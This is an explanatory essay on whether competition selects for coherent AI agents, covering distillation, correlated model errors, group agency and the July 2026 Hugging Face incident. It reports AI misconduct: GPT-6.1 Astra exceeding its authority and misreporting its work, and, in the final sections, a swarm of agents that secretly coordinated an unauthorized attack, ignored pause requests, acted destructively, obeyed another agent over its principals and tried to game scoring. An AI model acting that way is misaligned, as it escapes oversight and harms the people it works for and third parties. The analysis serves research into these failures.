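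Parent companies also protect some developers. Google, Meta and Alibaba earn most of their money from other businesses, so they can keep paying for AI research even when a model disappoints. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 131 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. The comparison is a little unfair because Scout was the smaller of the two Llama 4 models Meta released that month. Meta could still pay for a year of work on a replacement, Muse Spark, which scored 155. A startup might have had to sell itself after the same setback.

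Governments could also rescue a failing developer by lending it money or buying its services. None of the nine has needed such a rescue yet, so nobody knows how well this would protect developers from elimination.

### Whether incoherence has eliminated anything

None of these eliminations can be traced to incoherent behavior. Models lost first place because others scored higher, and developers withdrew models mostly to free capacity for newer ones or to have fewer to maintain. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority and misreported its work. The three startups stopped competing at the frontier largely because of the cost.

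However, customers may blame cost when the underlying problem is incoherence. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task on one widely used set of tests, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a customer's own jobs cost these amounts per attempt and the older model finishes every job. If the newer model lost track of 36 percent of its jobs and the customer had to pay to retry them, each finished job would cost about as much as with the older model. A customer who then went back to the older model might cite price, although the cause was the newer model's lack of persistence.

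Incoherence may also eliminate systems that never appear in any public list. Developers discard versions during training, and customers switch off individual agents without announcing it. The vending-machine agent that tried to contact the FBI would probably not have lasted a week in a real shop, but Anthropic's retirement dates wouldn't have reflected its removal, since other customers kept using the same model.

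Companies that rent out agents could check this in their own records by comparing renewal rates for steady and erratic agents that run on the same model at the same price.

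## Copying, distillation and shared base models

A developer that falls behind can copy the leader instead of leaving the market. Suppose ten developers sell one model each, and researchers score the models' run-to-run consistency from 0 to 1. One model scores 1 and the other nine score 0, so the average is 0.1. If the other nine developers then copy most of what makes the leader's model consistent, and their models reach 0.8, the average rises to 0.82, although no developer has gone out of business or lost a customer.

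In the Price equation, this gain counts as redesign if the unit is the developer, because every developer survives. If the unit is the model and each imitation is treated as the leader's offspring, the gain counts as selection, with a small loss in copying.

Copying also reduces the variation that selection acts on. If customers value consistency as much as before, the effect of selection in each round is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores. In this example the variance drops from 0.09 to 0.0036, so selection would work about 25 times more slowly. If the nine also copied one of the leader's faults exactly, selection among the ten could no longer make that fault less common.

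### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student takes over the teacher's behavior. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, since developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival that can't see the teacher's weights can still do it from outside:

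1. It writes many prompts that call for the abilities it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, sometimes asking for the reasoning step by step.
3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

The rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's work, or to invent tasks for reinforcement learning.

The student can learn only what the teacher's answers show, so the three kinds of coherence don't transfer equally well. To copy long-task persistence, the rival needs records of the teacher working through long tasks, which cost more to collect than single answers.

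The student's run-to-run consistency depends on how the rival filters the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher picks supplier A 70 percent of the time and supplier B the rest. A student that learns from one answer per question will tend to split its choices the same way. If the rival asks each question five times and keeps the most common answer, A will make up 84 percent of the training data, and the student could become more consistent than its teacher.

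Preference coherence is the hardest property to copy deliberately. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's preferences shift from one kind of task to another, and a student that imitates the teacher task by task would copy those shifts. A rival would have to look for contradictions between tasks in order to filter them out, and it has little reason to do this if customers don't notice the contradictions.

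### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, if both models started from the weights of the same base model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked about its favorite animal. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent.

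But the effect was fragile. LoRA, the training method in the title, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of added numbers. A setting called rank determines how many numbers it adds. Wolves appeared in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

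The student's preference for wolves also depended on seeing the same opening instruction as in training, which identified it as Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Without that instruction, wolves appeared in only 12.9 percent of answers, and this dependence is a small failure of coherence.

This route therefore spreads traits unreliably within a family of models, and it probably doesn't work between rivals with different base models. The tests also involved favorite animals and similar preferences, so it is an open question whether a teacher could pass on steadiness or circular preferences through lists of numbers.

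### How quickly followers catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test that involves assembling IKEA furniture.

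If rivals caught up in coherence as fast as they do in capability, in four months, a coherent type would have only about 17 weekly rounds of selection to spread before its advantage disappeared. In the two-type model with *s* at 0.1, each round multiplies the type's odds by 1/0.9, so 17 rounds would raise them about sixfold and take the type from 1 percent of the population to about 6 percent. After that, coherence would spread mostly by imitation.

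A short lag doesn't prove that followers copied anything, since developers with similar data and methods could reach the same results independently. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
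|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning for agents, tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the three companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but its post doesn't include those records or a response from any of the companies. Anthropic also competes with the companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) presents the claims as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. OpenAI is a competitor too, so its complaint adds some support but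 isn't independent confirmation.

If the allegations are true, they show what followers thought was worth copying. Two of the three campaigns concentrated on agents that use tools and write code, which often takes many steps. Copying those skills would spread persistence on long tasks. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone tried to copy consistent preferences. The figures also count only requests, so they don't show how much the student models improved.

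Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax reacted much faster than governments did to Prussia's military staff, which they copied only after it had helped win two wars.

Fast copying could also make coherence less profitable to develop. A developer that spends a year making its agents more coherent might have only four months before cheaper rivals offer the same thing. A similar problem appeared in the social learning tournament, where agents that only copied did well individually but discovered few new behaviors.

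### Family trees of open models

When developers publish a model's weights, other people can build on it. They often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, building family trees from the many model pages that name a parent model. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own.

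To measure resemblance, the researchers compared the words in each model's metadata, a short record of its license, languages, task and other features, giving rare words more weight. Two models from the same family were much more alike than two chosen at random, and a model resembled its children more than its grandchildren.

But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. If two children each differ from their parent by ten random changes, they differ from each other by about 20. If eight of the ten changes are the same in both, they differ by only four. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes happen quickly and tend to go in the same direction.

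| Trait | Direction of change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| License | From restrictive or commercial terms toward more permissive ones |
| Languages | From many languages toward English only |
| Documentation | From longer, handwritten descriptions toward shorter, automatically generated ones |
| Task | Roughly from extracting features of data to generating text, then to classification |

About 15 percent of child models had a different license from their parent model, and 23 percent had a different task. Some of the license changes appear to break the parent's terms, so Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs fear of legal action.

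These changes belong mostly in the redesign term of the Price equation. They also show that models inherit traits loosely enough for a trait to drift across a whole population within a few generations. But metadata don't measure what a model does. Two models with identical records could differ greatly in how consistently they pursue a goal such as buying coffee, and some sibling models may look alike only because the same software filled in their records.

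### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing models' answers gives a better idea of how much variation remains. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Across 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

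Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after controlling for those factors. The chance figures are an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met would agree more often than random guessers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Their score is:

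similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 83 percent, their similarity is about 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

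Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. Copying could be one cause, but so could training on the same data or learning the same facts about the world.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 prompts with no single right answer, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in advertisements for iPhone cases.

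Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt will always look somewhat alike. They found that even answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 70 to 72 percent. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from answering the same question. The shared question doesn't explain all of it, since pairs in the original study exceeded 80 percent similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

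In the same critique, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared it to a river. A customer who wanted a different metaphor would have gained little by switching to another developer, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

### Faults that every competitor shares

Selection works on differences, so it can't remove a fault that all competitors have. Suppose every purchasing agent on the market misreads one common date format and gets 6 percent of its orders wrong. Each agent also has faults of its own, which ruin up to another 4 percent. Customers who keep the best agents can lower the failure rate from as much as 10 percent toward 6 percent, but no further, even if the remaining failures cost them far more than the ones they avoid.

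This limit holds only while customers are choosing among these agents. A customer could go back to a human buyer or a fixed weekly order, which would select against AI agents as a group. A developer could also find and repair the fault. The repaired agent would then differ from the others, and selection or imitation could spread the repair.

Using AI models as judges can prevent even that. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if the judge would have made the same mistake, and can't reward a model for getting right what the judge gets wrong. A judge that also misreads the dates will penalize the repaired agent. Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A developer that relies on such judges to choose between versions could therefore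 select for the judges' own faults.

Exploiters also have more to gain from a fault that many agents share. A dealer may not bother to look for circular preferences that only one agent has, but finding a cycle shared by a million agents because they run on related models could be very profitable. This makes incoherence more harmful to the agents without giving any of them an advantage over the rest.

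### How many lineages are independent

The nine developers active in Epoch AI's data for early 2026 provide a starting point for counting lineages. But if their models share data, methods or each other's outputs, they amount to fewer than nine independent attempts. Statisticians make a similar adjustment when observations in a sample are correlated:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of lineages and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. A rough substitute for *ρ* is the agreement between models that Kim and colleagues measured, adjusted for chance as in Goel and colleagues' formula. This gives 0.40 for the first leaderboard and 0.34 for the second. The nine developers would then be equivalent to between 2.1 and 2.4 independent ones.

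Adding more developers would barely change this result. However many there are, the effective number can't exceed 2.5 with *ρ* at 0.40, or 2.9 with *ρ* at 0.34.

The estimate assumes that shared mistakes on exam questions are typical of models' behavior in general. Some of those mistakes come from tempting wrong answers rather than a shared origin, which makes the estimate too low. The nine lineages might be almost fully independent for a trait that rivals don't copy and that doesn't come from common data. A reasonable range is therefore two to nine independent lineages, and even with nine, luck strongly affects which one takes over.

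### Variation above the base model

Customers add prompts, tools and saved notes to base models, and some fine-tune the weights, so agents built on the same model can still behave in many different ways. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face, models trained further on general data for another 16 percent, and compressed versions for 4 percent. If these changes affect how coherent agents are, there is ample variation for selection to act on, even among agents that share a base model.

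Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse. Even under the ordinary prompt, some responses used less common metaphors, comparing time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. But Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that new prompts and settings didn't fix the lack of variety in code that a model wrote.

Selection can favor coherence only if the agents also differ in how coherent they are. A prompt that makes an agent cheerful does not fix circular preferences. A tool that makes the agent check its past orders could reduce them, and in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, changing only the prompts made agents more accurate.

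Fine-tuning may add less variety than the number of fine-tuned models suggests. If models fine-tuned from the same base change in the same direction, as Laufer and colleagues found for their metadata, a thousand of them could end up behaving much the same. An unnoticed fault in the base model is also likely to survive in most of them, because fine-tuners focus on their intended task.

The reply is therefore strongest for faults that customers can see and a rule or tool can fix. Such fixes might later reach the base models. If a developer trained its next model on records of the agents that customers had kept, it would distill the whole arrangement of prompts, tools and model into new weights, which rivals could then copy.

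## Whether competition makes groups of AI agents act as one agent

Customers can keep or drop whole teams of agents rather than individual agents. If they do this often, the team becomes the unit of selection, and competition might favor teams that behave like one agent with one set of goals. Selecting coherent members wouldn't be enough to produce such a team, because a group of coherent agents can still be incoherent.

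### How consistent agents contradict themselves as a group

Suppose three purchasing agents decide by majority vote whether an office should change coffee suppliers. They all agree that the office should switch if its current supplier is unreliable and the new one can deliver by Friday, and that otherwise it should stay.

| | Is the current supplier unreliable? | Can the new one deliver by Friday? | Should the office switch? |
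|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's own answers are consistent, but the group accepts both reasons for switching and then votes not to switch. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and much of Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) builds on it.

Adding members can make the problem worse. Suppose both reasons for switching are true and each agent judges each one independently. Three agents that are right 80 percent of the time will contradict themselves as a group in about 10 percent of cases. A group of 101 agents that are right 60 percent of the time will do so in about 96 percent of cases, because a majority will almost always accept each reason, but only about 36 percent of the agents will accept both.

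List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it meets three conditions: it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question. A group that wants to avoid contradictions must therefore drop at least one of these conditions. It could vote on the two reasons and derive the decision from them, but then the office would switch although two of the three agents oppose it. It could put one agent in charge. Or it could compare each vote with earlier ones and vote again whenever they conflict.

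All these solutions depend on how the group is organized, and some would let a group be more coherent than its members. But a group can also reach agreement by ignoring good information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that criticized one another's forecasts until pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the evidence they received was good. Both groups gave a single clear answer, so a customer selecting for unity would have kept them.

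### Competition between groups and within them

The cells of an animal descend from single-celled ancestors that reproduced independently. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes how such entities can become parts of a larger unit and share its reproductive fate, losing much of their autonomy. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat an evolved organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to one overall goal. Competition among its parts can destroy that unity.

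Imagine two teams of ten purchasing agents. Some agents spend time writing supplier notes that help everyone on their team. An agent's fitness is 1 plus the share of its team that writes notes, minus 0.2 if it writes them.

| Share of note-writers in the two teams | Share in each team after one round | Change across both teams |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 78% and 17% | 50% to 53% |
| 60% and 40% | 57% and 36% | 50% to 47% |
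| 50% and 50% | 46% and 46% | 50% to 46% |

Note-writers lose ground within every team, since agents that don't write notes get the same benefit without the cost. But when the teams differ enough, note-writers still gain ground overall, because the team with more of them grows by 64 percent and the other by only 16 percent. Competition between groups thus favors unity only if it outweighs competition within them. (In the Price equation, with teams as the members of the population, the gain belongs in the selection term and the losses in the other term.)

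The gain in the top row wouldn't last if the same two teams kept growing, because note-writers would continue to decline in both. Animals largely avoid this problem by starting life as a single cell, so almost all their cells have the same genes and selection within the body has little variation to act on. A company that builds a team from copies of one model with one set of instructions also starts with little variation among its agents. But it could reintroduce competition within the team by giving extra computing time to the agents with the best individual scores.

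Even bodies don't suppress internal competition completely. Rainey's example is transmissible cancer, in which cells from a dog or Tasmanian devil escape the body's control and spread from animal to animal as an independent lineage. The equivalent in a team of AI agents would be an agent that persuades users to copy it into other teams even though it harms its own.

Rainey distinguishes transitions among relatives, such as the cells of a body, from those among unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cells. Unrelated partners need some way to align their interests, and so do agents that work for different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures arise only when agents have different owners or keep information private, and that one act can be loyal to one owner and a failure for another. For example, a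 supplier's sales agent and an office's purchasing agent can work together on a delivery date, but the sales agent has good reason to hide the lowest price it would accept.

### Firms that someone could copy whole

Firms have competed for centuries, yet they still have plenty of internal conflict. Gwern Branwen argues that corporations vary and face selection but can't replicate, because they consist of people, who aren't easy to copy. He uses this to explain why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. A new branch may have the parent firm's name and handbook but lack the people who made the parent successful.

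Breeders use a simple formula that shows how much this matters:

gain per generation = share of the parents' advantage inherited × parents' advantage

Suppose the firms that reproduce score 20 points above average on some measure of coherence. The next generation is only 2 points more coherent if their offspring keep 10 percent of that advantage, but 19 points more if they keep 95 percent.

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that firms staffed entirely by AI could have this kind of inheritance. A company could copy its best engineer, or a team that works well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also put copies of its chief executive in every management job, so that all decisions followed from one vision. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, says he is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

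In Patel's interview *Gwern*, Branwen says that once developers can copy individual models perfectly, "the unit of selection can move way up". He imagines a company with a standard package of models made up of a programmer, a manager and perhaps a lawyer. The company would copy the package wherever it needed a new department, make random changes to the copies and keep whichever performed best. He suggests selecting whole packages because developers can train each model but can't really train how the models interact.

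Developers have since begun to train how agents interact, too. For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot AI trained a coordinator to divide a job among many helper agents and rewarded it partly for the final result, while keeping the helpers' weights fixed. Such training could make a team more unified through redesign, without any competition between teams.

In an analysis he calls speculative, Rainey considers groups that include both humans and AI. Businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, someone could install that system elsewhere and recruit new staff to work with it. Market competition could then favor the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Those combinations would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's decisions.

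Better copying would make selection among firms faster, but it wouldn't by itself make any firm more unified, because a perfect copy of a firm with quarreling departments would have the same quarrels. Employees who are copies of the boss can easily work against each other if one has to cut costs and another has to speed up deliveries, although Patel claims that such copies would have no goals of their own. Trhlik and colleagues found that even a single model's preferences change with its task.

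Patel's forecast also gives a reason to expect weaker selection. He thinks AI will make coordination inside a firm so much easier that firms grow much larger. With fewer firms, luck would have more influence on which ones survived. Patel thinks markets would still act as an outside check, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want. Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly treats markets and evolution as slow but reliable tests of faster planning.

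### Why teams of agents fail

Current teams are a long way from Patel's unified firm. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of teams at work in seven software frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted failures in 1,642 of these records into 14 types, which fall into three groups:

- System design: the instructions or roles are faulty, or an agent doesn't follow them.
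- Misalignment between agents: they misunderstand one another, or one of them wanders off the task.
- Verification: the team stops too early or accepts work that is wrong.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories and gives rates that it attributes to its own agents' runs. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3 percent, including 7.4 percentage points from agents going off task and 6.8 from agents failing to ask for clarification. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for only 2.7 points. So agents in those runs more often misjudged what to do than refused to cooperate.

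*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better base models alone won't fix all these failures, because even capable agents can fail in a badly organized group. This agrees with List and Pettit's theorem, but the theorem concerns contradictory votes, and many of these failures are ordinary mistakes.

How a team is organized also affects how far mistakes spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model in which each agent does a separate part of a job and one uncorrected error ruins the whole job. If ten agents each make an error 2 percent of the time, the job fails 18 percent of the time. If a central agent checks their work and catches three-quarters of the errors, the job fails 5 percent of the time.

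The same paper cites measurements in which independent agents had 17.2 times the error rate of a single agent, while centrally coordinated agents had 4.4 times the rate. In the simple model, this multiplier can't exceed the number of agents, so a team of fewer than 18 with a multiplier of 17.2 must have been spreading errors in some other way.

However, checking leaves agents with fewer tokens for the task itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of agents on six benchmarks. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, teams without a leader 26.1, centrally coordinated teams 27.7, and teams that combined both arrangements 44.3. All had the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average, or roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the combined arrangement. The teams therefore used much of their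 budget to talk to one another.

After controlling for other factors, the study also found no significant link between how much a team amplified errors and how well it performed. A central checker is therefore most likely to help when a job splits into separate parts, errors are easy to recognize, and a single error has serious consequences.

According to *ToMAS* (2026), simpler systems generally beat teams of agents when both have the same budget. Running one agent several times and keeping its best answer often works just as well as using a team. This is a problem for the idea that competition will unify groups, because customers who are unhappy with a team whose agents conflict can go back to a single agent instead of looking for a more unified team. If they do, competition will eliminate teams instead of improving them.

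### How unified the agents in the Hugging Face incident were

The largest known case of AI agents organizing themselves is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

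In some ways the group resembled one agent. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. They divided the work and reached some milestones that METR thinks a lone agent probably couldn't have reached. One coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

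The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could change the file. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. The owner thanked it after returning.

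But these rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found its work overwritten despite its request to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. But METR found only 429 signed messages, and at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

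OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent stopped because it recognized that its plan was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to proceed.

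Some agents with little to lose risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This looks like the self-sacrifice of cells in a body, but recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and told at least one that it had no chance of scoring anyway. Agents that wrote notes also gave up almost nothing by doing so. One agent that was about to finish and had a good chance of passing canceled a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

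The group's main project rested on a mistake. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unnecessary goal for days, which shows that a group can act together on a mistaken belief.

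METR may also have overestimated how well the agents coordinated, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that this model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents' activities were.

### What held the agents together

The group formed within hours, far too quickly for selection against less unified groups to have shaped it. An earlier message board had attracted fewer agents, but neither it nor the later board produced copies of itself, and successful agents didn't multiply.

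Shared weights are a more likely explanation. About 95 percent of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI research model, and METR thinks the rest were probably all GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because the same or similar models were working on the same or similar tasks. Shared weights may also help explain why so many agents accepted the same mistaken belief about scoring, since models with a common base tend to have the same faults.

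The agents also shared a problem and had little reason to compete over it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent that found a general way to pass would have helped all the others without losing anything. By contrast, identical agents bidding for the same coffee have opposing goals.

Training also contributed. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorized communication began when its models applied this training to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Such communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Training may therefore have selected for behavior that made individual agents more inclined to cooperate, but it did not select among competing groups. Customers did not influence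 this selection either, because OpenAI never intended to release the model.

Some of the group's conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. Another agent apparently reinvented mailboxes about five hours later, and others copied the idea, partly because the main list of messages had become too long to read easily.

A company could therefore get a fairly unified group by running many copies of one model on one job. Competition would matter more for the problems that remained, such as ignored requests and overwritten work, if customers noticed them and chose between whole teams of agents. Developers may also make agents less likely to act as one. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make its agents less likely to join a group that nobody asked them to form.
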